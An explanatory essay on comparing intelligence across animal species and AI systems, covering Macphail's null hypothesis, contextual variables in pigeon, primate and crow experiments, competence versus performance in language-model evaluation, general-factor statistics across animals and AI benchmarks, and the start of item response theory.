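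Systematically varying the test conditions takes a lot of work, and Macphail noted that researchers had rarely done it. Five variables with four settings each give 1,024 combinations. Changing one variable at a time reduces these to 16, but can miss the combination that matters.

In early studies using the matching test, pigeons learned to match the training pictures but mostly failed to apply the rule to new ones. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, trace the failures to two details of training. In one study, pigeons that had to peck the sample 10 or 20 times before the other pictures appeared could match new pictures, while those that pecked it once or not at all could not. The extra pecks probably made them treat the sample as separate from the choices. A later team required 20 pecks, but its birds unexpectedly failed. It had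 trained them with two pictures, whereas the earlier study had used three. Two pictures can appear in only four arrangements, which a pigeon can memorise, but three can appear in twelve. With three pictures and 20 pecks, the birds passed. An experimenter who began with two pictures and one peck, and then changed only one of these, would have seen only failures.

Another method is to make the task harder while keeping everything else the same. In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, Thomas describes giving rats 300 problems in which they had to choose the odd object out. Each problem had five trials with the same objects. The rats soon did better than chance on the second trial of a new problem, but never on the first. They could evidently perceive the objects and wanted the reward, since the objects and reward were the same on both trials. They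 seem to have quickly learned which object earned the reward in each problem without grasping the idea of oddness.

Thomas had trouble publishing this result and suspected that other researchers had similar failures in their files. This is awkward for Macphail, who would accept a difference between species only after a consistent series of published failures. If journals prefer successes, the published record will make species look more alike than they are.

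### Which hypothesis should be the default?

In the subtitle of *Species differences in intelligence*, Kalat (1987) asked Macphail, "Which null hypothesis?" Researchers could assume that species are equally intelligent, or that they differ in intellect as they do in eyesight and running speed, until someone shows otherwise. The experiments had settled so little that they were unlikely to overturn whichever assumption researchers started with.

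Macphail thought that if scientists fail to find differences in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, they should accept that there are none. Delius, in *Clever pigeons and another hypothesis*, compared this to arguing that cigarettes are harmless because nobody has proved that they damage health. He had no objection to equality as a working hypothesis, and his own experiments had raised the reputation of pigeons, which even beat people at recognising certain rotated shapes. But he asked whether anyone had proved equality beyond reasonable doubt. He continued to assume that pigeons were less intelligent than chimpanzees and more intelligent than goldfish, based partly on common sense and partly on circumstantial evidence.

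Delius seems right about the logic. Failing to find a difference is good evidence of equality only if the experiments would probably have detected a real difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance that two species are equal, and an experiment reports a difference 5% of the time when they are. Finding no difference raises the probability of equality to 54% if the experiment would detect a real difference 20% of the time, and to 90% if it would detect one 90% of the time. Studies with only a few animals are often closer to the 20% case. Macphail conceded that there was "still far too little evidence" to adopt his hypothesis with confidence, though he also listed it among his conclusions.

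Researchers should therefore not accept either assumption by default. They can reasonably start with a guess, perhaps based on the animals' brains and behaviour, but if they report no difference, they should also estimate how large a difference the experiment could have missed.

### How the hypothesis has fared

Colombo and Scarf reviewed several tests that had once seemed to show a difference between monkeys and pigeons. In one, the animals learned to touch four or five pictures in a fixed order, and then had to touch pairs of them in the same order. Monkeys did well on every pair. Pigeons did well on pairs that included the first or last picture, but guessed on pairs from the middle of the list. It looked as though monkeys remembered the list and pigeons had learned a few rules about its ends.

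The usual test suddenly replaced the full list with a mixture of all the pairs. When researchers instead included 4 trials with a middle pair among 36 ordinary trials with a four-picture list, all four pigeons did very well. They had known the order of the middle pictures, but the abrupt change in the usual test had apparently disrupted their performance. This doesn't prove that pigeons use the list as monkeys do. Monkeys take longer to respond when the first picture of a pair comes later in the list, as if they were running through it from the beginning, but pigeons showed no such delay in the original tests.

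Colombo and Scarf conclude that Macphail was right that nonhuman species don't differ qualitatively in intelligence, but wrong that they don't differ quantitatively. They suggest that the main difference is how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the conditions for an animal to show what it can do. For example, a monkey can learn the matching rule from two pictures and one touch, while a pigeon needs three pictures and 20 pecks.

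This makes sense if flexibility is part of intelligence, but how much help an animal needs also depends on the test the experimenter starts with. In 1981 pigeons did worse than rats in a maze with food at the ends of several arms. Four years later other researchers changed the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the earlier rats. Macphail called the changes relatively minor. In a commentary on his article, Timothy Johnston objected that they included up to 200 training trials and coloured cards to mark the arms. Rats need neither, which he took as a sign that they have better spatial memory. But he also cited an experiment in which pigeons matched the rats without special training when they flew between widely spaced perches instead of walking along alleys. The extra help seems to have made up for a maze that suited rats better, so the amount of help the pigeons needed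 would have depended on the maze as well as on their ability.

Bastos and Taylor are less sympathetic to Macphail. In *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), they argue that if contextual variables explained the differences in scores, distantly related animals should differ most, because their senses and habits are least alike. Yet great apes, parrots and members of the crow family can all follow a hidden object when someone moves the container it is in, while ring doves and several mammals fail. Many of the animals that fail can find an object they have watched someone hide, so they must understand something about the basic task. This makes poor eyesight or lack of interest a less plausible explanation for their failure.

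The argument makes a difference in ability more likely but doesn't prove one, since following a container may also require more attention or a better understanding of human hands. Bastos and Taylor give an example involving hands. In a study of 36 species, an experimenter repeatedly hid food in one place and then visibly moved it to another, to see whether animals could resist searching the old place. New Caledonian crows did badly on this task until they had practised following human hands, and then did about as well as great apes.

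Specialists remain divided over Macphail's claims. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) introduced a collection of articles on his work, and reported that nearly all the contributors supported his denial of qualitative differences, but that most accepted quantitative ones. They seem to overstate his support, because they count an article on number by the neuroscientist Andreas Nieder, who explicitly argues that qualitative differences exist.

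### Humans, macaques and crows judging number

Nieder's article describes an unusually well-matched comparison of people, monkeys and crows. Each subject sees a group of dots, waits briefly, and then has to respond if the next group contains the same number. The researchers varied the size and spacing of the dots so that only their number reliably indicated a match. The groups appeared too briefly for people to count the larger ones.

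Nieder (2020), in *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, compares the species by their Weber fractions. A Weber fraction is the smallest difference from a given number that a subject can detect, as a proportion of that number. With a fraction of 0.5, for example, a subject can just tell 10 dots from 15. Lower fractions mean finer judgement.

| | 20 humans | 2 macaques | 2 crows |
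|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups (2 to 5 dots) | – | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Larger groups (4 to 30 dots) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| Dots shown one after another (1 to 4) | – | 0.31 | 0.59 |

The monkeys were more precise than the crows in every comparison, which seems to contradict Macphail's claim that there are no quantitative differences. But Nieder acknowledges that in the test with larger groups, the wrong options were further from the right ones for the crows than for the monkeys, so the crows had less need to be precise. The other two comparisons don't have this problem, and they show smaller gaps.

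Two monkeys and two crows are also very few animals from which to judge their species. Nieder reports that the differences are statistically significant, but his tests treat the different numbers of dots, not the animals, as the sample (four numbers for the small groups). The tests therefore show only that these two monkeys were more precise than these two crows. A third monkey had similar scores on small groups, which adds a little evidence about monkeys in general.

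People and macaques had the same average for larger groups, but this doesn't show that they are equally good with numbers, because the brief display prevented people from counting, which is how they normally get an exact answer. A test that gives everyone the same conditions can fairly measure one ability, here rough estimation, and still leave out the ability that separates the species in everyday life.

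Nieder's case for qualitative differences is weaker. Apart from people, only monkeys, apes and some birds have mastered flexible judgements of exactly this kind, and he predicts that amphibians and reptiles never will. However, he says that nobody had yet trained rodents and many other vertebrates to make these judgements, so we can't conclude that those animals are unable to. Scarf and Colombo (2020), in *Columban Simulation Project 2.0*, describe a study of a related task, putting groups in order of size. Researchers gave four pigeons almost the same training that two monkeys had received. The pigeons practised with groups of one to three items and could then order groups of up to nine.

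### Apes and young children

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a set of 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks tested understanding of the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward or choosing the larger amount, and others tested social skills, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* calls this set the most comprehensive available for non-human primates.

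| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

If children were ahead because of greater general intelligence, we would expect them to lead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that young children have special skills for learning from other people, which later give them access to their culture's accumulated knowledge.

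The social tasks were probably less fair than the physical ones. The experimenter was human, so the apes, unlike the children, had to read the gestures of another species. Frans de Waal and other primatologists raised this objection soon afterwards. Apes that had watched a skilled ape might have done better, though such a test would be hard to run the same way for all three groups.

The tie on physical tasks is also difficult to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that their results were largely comparable with those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* later reported that ravens also did about as well as apes. These results may fit Macphail's view, but they could also mean that the tests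 are too coarse to detect the differences between these animals. In that case, the tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is less impressive. Because the children were so young, the study of chimpanzees and toddlers also can't show how adult humans compare with adult chimpanzees.

### Ayumu and the practised students

The most famous test on which a chimpanzee beat people had a different flaw. In a study published in 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa in Kyoto flashed five numerals at scattered positions on a touchscreen, then covered them with white squares. Participants had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% of trials right. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short to look around the screen, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed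 near 80%. Many people took this as proof that young chimpanzees have better memories of this kind than humans.

Unlike the students, Ayumu had practised with numerals for years. Training chimpanzees on such tasks takes a long time. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023) describes daily sessions in which six chimpanzees learned to touch numerals up to 19 in order. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns let two people practise Ayumu's task, and both became as accurate as he was. A year later Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two students far outperformed him after practice.

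Four people is a tiny sample, but enough to refute the claim that humans can't do what Ayumu did. It isn't enough to show that people are generally better, because we don't know how many people could reach that level or how well other chimpanzees would do with the same training. Unequal practice can unfairly make either species look superior, and in this case it favored the chimpanzee.

### Chimpanzees weighing evidence

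Researchers can also learn about an ability from how an animal succeeds. In 2025 *Science* published a study of rescued chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. In *Chimps can do something that AI can't*, Flam (2025) reports that the chimpanzees chose between two canisters, one of which might contain a treat such as apple slices. Sometimes they could see the food through a window, and sometimes they only heard something rattle. The researchers then added, removed or changed the evidence and let them choose again. The study had five parts, with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each.

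In one part, the chimpanzees discovered that what looked like fruit was only a picture. They then ignored it and found the food by going back to weaker clues they remembered. An animal that had only learned to pick the canister where it last saw fruit would have chosen the one with the picture. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and the anthropologist Brian Hare think the chimpanzees were assessing what they did and didn't know.

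The study is good evidence that chimpanzees can revise a choice when they have reason to, but it doesn't show that they rank above other animals or AI systems. As Macphail insisted, nobody can show that one species is superior to another without testing both. Flam's column puts chimpanzees above AI systems in its title and supports this with a report that chatbots often give confident wrong answers, but nobody gave the chatbots the same problem or a suitable version of it.

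### Competence and performance in machines

Psychologists distinguish between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone actually does on a given occasion. A student can do well on a test by cheating, or do badly because of anxiety despite knowing the material. Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in a 2020 article, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he argued that differences in how people and machines take a test can hide what each can do. For example, human eyes see fine detail only at the centre of view, while an image-recognition program receives the whole picture in equal detail. Firestone suggested giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to suit each.

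In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unevenly. When a language model does well, critics are quick to suggest that it succeeded without the underlying competence. When it does badly, they seldom ask whether it has the competence but something else got in the way. Millière and Rathkopf call this failure to consider other causes auxiliary oversight.

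Their examples include a study of nested sentences such as "The keys that the man whom the dogs chase holds are rusty". Each verb has to agree with the right noun, so "are" has to agree with "keys", even though two other nouns and two other verbs come in between. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. But as with Ayumu and the students, only one side had practised. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023, giving the models a few examples before each question. They then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

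The examples might have taught the models the rule instead of revealing that they already knew it. The models' success on deeper nesting makes this less likely, since copying the examples wouldn't have been enough. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank used a method that involves no teaching. They compared a model's answer when asked which of two sentences is better, for example "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", with the probability it gave to each sentence. The probabilities often revealed more grammatical knowledge than the answers did. Answering a question about grammar takes an extra skill, which smaller models in particular might lack.

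### Dismissing an unfamiliar method

The other mistake that Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, concerns success. It is the assumption that a machine can't really have an ability if it solves the problem differently from people. They illustrate it with addition.

Imagine two programs that add whole numbers from 0 to 999 without error. The first looks up each answer in a stored table of a million sums. The second has learned a procedure, though not the one children learn at school. Neither works like a person. When given 4,512 + 2,309, the first program fails because the sum isn't in its table, while the second still gives 6,821. It is reasonable to deny that the first program can add in general on the basis of that failure, whereas the only objection to the second is that its method is strange.

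Real networks can be strange in this way. Researchers led by Neel Nanda trained a small network to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2, and found that it had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle. Partway through training, it had already developed this general method, but the answers it had memorised earlier interfered, and it kept making mistakes on new sums until those answers faded. Someone who judged it only by its score at that stage would have made the mistake called auxiliary oversight, concluding that it had no general method.

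In vision, too, people have sometimes mistaken one way of doing a task for the only way. Some researchers had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that feedback might not be necessary.

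A system's method is still useful evidence because it can help us predict where the system will fail, which a high score on familiar questions may not. Colombo and Scarf similarly warn that two animal species may produce the same graph of results by different processes. It is a mistake to treat an unfamiliar process as a failure in itself without checking whether it works on new cases.

### When an excuse is testable

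If hunger, hands, instructions or memory can explain away a failure, it may seem that no failure could count against an animal's or a machine's intelligence. Zentall, in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, suspects that Macphail's hypothesis may be impossible to disprove, because no experimenter can be sure that every condition suits the animal. A company could defend a language model in the same way, by saying after each failure that someone had asked the wrong question.

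An excuse for a poor result can be tested if the person offering it names the obstacle and predicts what will happen when it is removed. For example, language models had done well on analogy puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" In 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the scrambled alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a programming environment.

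This reply can be tested. If it is right, the models should do much better on the scrambled puzzles when they have a tool for counting. They should also make mistakes when they count letters in a scrambled alphabet without solving an analogy, and do better on scrambled puzzles that need less counting. If they counted perfectly and still failed the puzzles, the reply would be wrong. Millière and Rathkopf note that people have to keep track of positions too, but people may find this easy if they can look back at the alphabet.

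Experimenters can also vary computing time, much as Bitterman proposed to vary hunger, to check whether a lack of it explains a failure. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a language model that can go over a problem internally any number of times before it answers. One problem was to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few passes and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Its early answer would therefore have been poor evidence that it couldn't understand the sentence, although lack of time would not have been a good explanation for the error if more passes had never helped.

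The help must not supply the ability being tested. Pigeons have passed a version of a test in which chimpanzees use a mirror to find a mark on their own bodies, but only after researchers trained the pigeons in the steps. The psychologist Gordon Gallup, who devised the original test, objected that rewarding an animal for closer and closer imitations of a behaviour doesn't show that the imitation has the same source as the original. One safeguard is to give the same help to a system that we have good reason to think lacks the ability. If that system also passes, the help is producing the result.

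Each failed excuse should also count as evidence that the system lacks the ability being tested. Suppose we think it equally likely that a system has the ability or lacks it, and we try five promising changes to the test. Each change would produce a pass 50% of the time if the system had the ability and 5% of the time if it didn't. If all five fail, and the results are independent, the probability that the system has the ability drops from 50% to about 4%. We can reach that conclusion without a complete list of contextual variables. Someone who says only that *something* must have gone wrong has made no prediction, and so gives us no reason to change the estimate.

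Experimenters who keep changing a test until the subject passes risk crediting it with an ability it lacks. If each version has a 5% chance of an accidental pass, twenty versions have a 64% chance of producing at least one. When a pass follows many failures, experimenters therefore need to repeat it with new materials before counting it as an ability the earlier tests missed.

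## What correlations between abilities show

To find out whether abilities are correlated, researchers give many subjects a range of tests and check whether those who do well on one also do well on the others. Among people, they usually do. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in school marks in 1904, and later researchers have found it in many populations and with very different tests. The general factor, or g, is a statistical summary of this tendency, and people often cite it as evidence that general intelligence is a single capacity.

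### Extracting a factor from a table of scores

A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise and fall exactly together, and a correlation of 0 means that they show no such tendency. Suppose a large group of pupils takes three tests, and their scores correlate like this:

| | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Arithmetic | – | 0.56 |

In the simplest model, each score has two parts, one from a factor that affects all three tests and one specific to that test. A test's *loading* is its correlation with the common factor. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.63 and dividing by 0.56 therefore gives the square of the vocabulary loading, 0.81. So vocabulary has a loading of 0.9, arithmetic 0.8 and puzzles 0.7.

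Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or about 65% on average.

French and English marks in Spearman's data had a correlation of 0.67, so one mark accounts for about 45% (0.67 × 0.67) of the variation in the other. Popular accounts sometimes forget to square the correlation, which here would give 67%.

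Testing the model properly takes at least four tests, because some set of loadings will usually fit three exactly. If a fourth test correlates with vocabulary at 0.54, its loading must be 0.6, so it should correlate with arithmetic at 0.48 and with puzzles at 0.42. If it doesn't, one factor is not enough. Even random scores will correlate a little by chance, so researchers often run the same calculation on random numbers and keep only the factors that are larger than the random ones.

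### The same correlations without a common cause

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed a different explanation. In an example of it, the pupils have no general capacity, only 10,000 small abilities that vary independently of one another. The tests draw on random sets of these abilities: 8,100 for vocabulary, 6,400 for arithmetic and 4,900 for puzzles. A pupil's score on a test is the sum of the abilities it draws on.

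Vocabulary and arithmetic will then have about 5,184 small abilities in common (81% of 6,400). The correlation between two such sums is the number of abilities they share divided by the square root of the product of their sizes, which is 5,184 ÷ 7,200, or 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.63 for vocabulary and puzzles and 0.56 for arithmetic and puzzles. These are the correlations in the table, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

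Abilities might also help one another develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook, so reading and mathematics could become correlated even if they were unrelated at first.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. The regularity is well established. In people, one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores, and factors from separately designed sets of tests correlate at above 0.95. Thomson's model also predicts this agreement, without a single underlying capacity, because two large sets of tests would each draw on most of the same small abilities.

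### Differences within a group and between groups

If a teacher added 50 marks to every pupil's score on every test, the correlations would stay the same. A factor describes how the members of a group differ, so it leaves out anything that helps them all equally. Language might give every person a large advantage over every chimpanzee but hardly affect the correlations between people's test scores. Yudkowsky similarly argues that someone trying to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay up rather than why some pigeons fly faster than others.

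As Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note, g is a feature of the population tested and does not measure how general any one member is. If a hundred pocket calculators were tested on addition, subtraction and division, the ones with failing batteries would do badly at everything. Scores on the three tests would therefore correlate strongly and produce a large general factor, although calculators can only do arithmetic. A hundred identical copies of a very versatile mind would produce no factor, because their scores would never differ.

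Correlations within a group can even have the opposite sign from those between groups. Here are invented scores for three animals from each of two species:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Species A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Species B | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 |

Within each species, the animals that do better on one test do worse on the other, and the correlation is −1. Across all six animals, the correlation is about 0.95, because species B scores far higher on both tests. Both figures are correct, but the first describes differences among members of the same species, while the second mostly reflects differences between species.

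### Within animal species

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) review the animal evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence* and say that recent studies of rodents and primates appear consistent with general intelligence. But they also say that researchers need to check whether the factor in these studies really is general intelligence, especially in primates. Arden and Zietsch (2017) state their objection in the title of their commentary, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

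Animals' scores on different tests are only weakly correlated. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 of these correlations and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. Squaring that average shows that scores on one test account for only about 3% of the variation in scores on another.

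Individual studies report larger figures. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, a general factor in studies of this kind typically accounts for around 40% of the variation. But many studies use the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible, including variation specific to single tests. If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.25, the first component captures 40% of the variation, which is (1 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 5. With five completely unrelated tests it would still capture 20%, and more in a small sample because of chance correlations.

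Many of the samples are small. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, describes three earlier studies that each looked for a general factor in 15 correlations between tasks. Of the 15 correlations, 6 were below 0.25 in one study, 8 in another and 12 in the third. Such studies typically had fewer than 20 animals.

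Results for our nearest relatives are mixed. Esther Herrmann's team, whose tests compared apes with toddlers, also studied differences among individual chimpanzees. *A Modular Mind?* reports that one factor was not enough to explain them. More recently, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) reported *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

Even a strong factor could come from a contextual variable, since an animal that is keen to take part may do better on every test. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* treats the common factor it found in dogs as a statistical construct that still needs validation. As a first check, the researchers tested whether the factor was related to how much the dogs explored and how much they liked new things. Exploring may improve a dog's abilities by giving it more chances to learn, but a dog that likes new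 things may also just be more willing to try an unfamiliar test.

### Between primate species

To study differences between species, researchers can treat each species as a single subject. *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G* (Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis, 2014) did this with 69 primate species. The researchers used a database covering more than 4,000 articles to count published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning and extracting hidden food. They took reports of deception from a survey of primatologists. They then adjusted the counts for how much scientists had studied each species. A single factor, which they call G, accounted for 61.7% of the reliable variation.

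Related species are not independent cases. If one ancestral monkey became good at both innovation and tool use, and ten living species inherited both abilities, they would look like ten separate pieces of evidence for a link that arose only once. Fernandes and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on differences between branches of the family tree, and the loadings hardly changed (the two sets correlated at 0.951). This suggests that the abilities repeatedly evolved together, which makes it better evidence than most single-species studies provide.

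A correlation between abilities doesn't show that they are one ability. A monkey whose food is inside hard shells may benefit from using tools, inventing new techniques and watching its elders, so evolution could favour several separate abilities in the same species. The categories also overlap, because an ape that fishes termites out of a mound with a stick is both using a tool and extracting hidden food. The researchers kept reports that counted towards more than one ability. An earlier analysis by Simon Reader and colleagues left such reports out and still found a factor accounting for 58% to 65% of the variation, so double counting is probably not the main reason for the correlation.

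If two species differed only in a common factor, the gap between them on each test would be proportional to that test's loading on the factor. In the example with the pupils, the gap would be largest for vocabulary and smallest for puzzles. Across the five primate abilities, loadings and average gaps between species correlated at 0.985. Tool use had the highest loading and the largest gaps, while deception had the lowest loading and the smallest gaps.

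That correlation has only five data points, one for each ability, but the researchers used the number of species, 69, to calculate its statistical significance. With five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.78 to almost 1. Their correction for measurement error raised the figure to 1.05. A true correlation can't exceed 1, and they call the result a small overcorrection. Even with five points, chance alone probably doesn't explain the correlation, but reporting habits could. If observers seldom report a behaviour, most species will have counts near zero, so the gaps will be small and the loading will probably be low.

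Direct tests have not always agreed. *A Modular Mind?* reports that when Schmitt's team gave macaques and baboons the same tests as apes, a general factor could not explain the differences between species. The larger study's 69 species are all non-human primates, so it also can't show whether G explains the gap between chimpanzees and people.

### Across AI models

AI researchers can do the same analysis with models as the subjects and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as the tests. An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors described the scores better than one. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to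 be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so the abilities did not always improve together. The three factors still fitted the data poorly, which the researchers expected with only 29 models.

Most studies from 2026 have found a larger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Three other studies also tried to remove the effect of a model's size or release date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used a public leaderboard of models of known size. Krakauer studied major releases. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used more recent models and counted each reasoning-effort setting separately.

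| | Sample | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | average correlation 0.64 | 0.48 (for size) |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | first component 90% | 77% (for date) |
| Zhu | 96 model settings, 12 benchmarks | first factor 74.5% | 59.6% (for date) |

The percentages are not directly comparable because Krakauer's are shares of all the variation in the scores, while Zhu's are shares of only the variation that three factors together explain. Zhu's drop of 14.9 points is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33.

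Size and date can create correlations between otherwise unrelated abilities. If ability in law and ability in chemistry each correlate with model size at 0.7, they will correlate with each other at 0.49 even if nothing else connects them. Mixing old and new models has the same effect as mixing the two species in the invented table, since early models were bad at nearly everything and recent ones are good at most of it. But in all three studies, much of the correlation remained after the adjustment.

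Shared training data could explain some of the remaining correlation. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If a company adds better text about law, chemistry and programming, its next model may improve at all three, even if it learns each one separately. Companies also know the popular benchmarks and try to do well on all of them. None of these studies adjusts for the content of the training data, so we don't know how much of the factor that content explains.

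Kearns argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. When Kearns added size to the analysis and allowed for a curved relationship between ability and score, the single dominant factor, with 72% of the shared variation, split into three with 41%, 36% and 14%. However, allowing for the curve without adding size gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve, not the adjustment for size, seems to have split the dominant factor. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation of the scores raised the first factor's share to about 92%. The amount of generality in these studies therefore depends partly on how the analyst treats the scores.

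Adjusting for size may also remove the general ability we are looking for. Larger networks may do better on so many tests because they are better at learning in general. If so, subtracting the effect of size would also subtract most of that ability. Zhu makes a related point about release dates, since newer models really are better.

Krakauer thinks the general factor may be breaking up as companies develop models that specialise in reasoning. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. But the earlier group had eight models and the later one four, so a single unusual model could have caused much of the fall.

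Krakauer also removed the first component and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. Most of this negative correlation results from the arithmetic of removing the component. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. Five such remainders have an average correlation of about −0.25 even without specialisation.

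The factor is useful in practice, whatever causes it. Zhu predicted models' scores on benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use from their other scores. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation and several factors together for 81%, though the simple average did better with a different family of prediction methods. Someone choosing between similar models can therefore learn a lot from one overall score. But these correlations come from language models that companies built in similar ways, and they may not hold for a system with a very different design. They also don't put models and people on the same scale, which would require both to answer the same questions.

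### Mars probes and Fermat's Last Theorem

Yudkowsky counts g as some evidence for general intelligence, but thinks that comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a much stronger hint. Humans can land probes on Mars and prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers, while chimpanzees can do neither. Because one species can do two things that look so different, he infers that both depend on something in common.

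To turn this into a correlation, we could give each species a 1 or a 0 for each achievement. Humans get two 1s and every other species gets two 0s, so the correlation is exactly 1. But the same is true of any two things that only humans do, such as landing probes on Mars and baking cakes. Adding more species would not add another case in which either achievement occurs.

One case can still be evidence. If two unrelated abilities had each appeared in one of 70 species at random, they would have landed in the same species only once in 70 times. The coincidence is therefore a good reason to reject the idea that the abilities have nothing to do with each other. (It is a little weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky chose the two examples knowing that humans had done both.)

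But few people hold that idea. A more serious alternative is that humans have several distinct abilities and a culture that accumulates knowledge. Both achievements need advanced mathematics and centuries of written records, so this view also predicts that the same species would have both. Suppose this is certain if humans have a single general capacity and 90% likely if they have several abilities linked by culture. Someone who initially considered the two explanations equally likely should then be only 53% confident in the single capacity.

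Culture seems to be at least part of the answer. Ten thousand years ago, people had brains much like ours but could neither land probes nor prove theorems about whole numbers. Even now, the engineers who land probes are seldom the mathematicians who prove such theorems.

Better evidence for a common basis would come from lineages that became intelligent separately. Crows and apes both evolved impressive problem-solving abilities. If the same wide range of abilities occurred together in each, despite their different brains and ways of life, a common basis would be more plausible. AI systems could provide another case, but a language model is not an independent one because it learned from human writing.

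## Comparing people and AI systems on a common scale

When researchers say that an AI system has reached "human level" on a test, they usually mean that it matched the average score of the people they could recruit, who are often students or paid online workers. With other people or other questions, the same system might have scored well above or well below the human average. To compare its ability with a person's, we need a common scale, on which the same value means the same level of ability for both.

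A common scale has to meet three conditions. The difficulty of each question must not depend on who answers it. "Human" must refer to a definite group of people, because schoolchildren and physicists set very different standards. And there must be evidence that a score means the same thing for a person as for an AI system.

### Ability and difficulty on one curve

Many large educational tests use item response theory, which places people's abilities and the difficulties of questions on the same line. (An "item" is a question.) The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two:

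chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here e is about 2.718, and s is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If a question has a difficulty of 3 and s is 1, a test-taker with an ability of 3 has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% for an ability of 4 and 88% for 5, and falls to 27% for 2 and 12% for 1. On a graph, these points lie on an S-shaped curve that is steepest where ability equals the question's difficulty. If s were 2, an ability of 4 would give an 88% chance.

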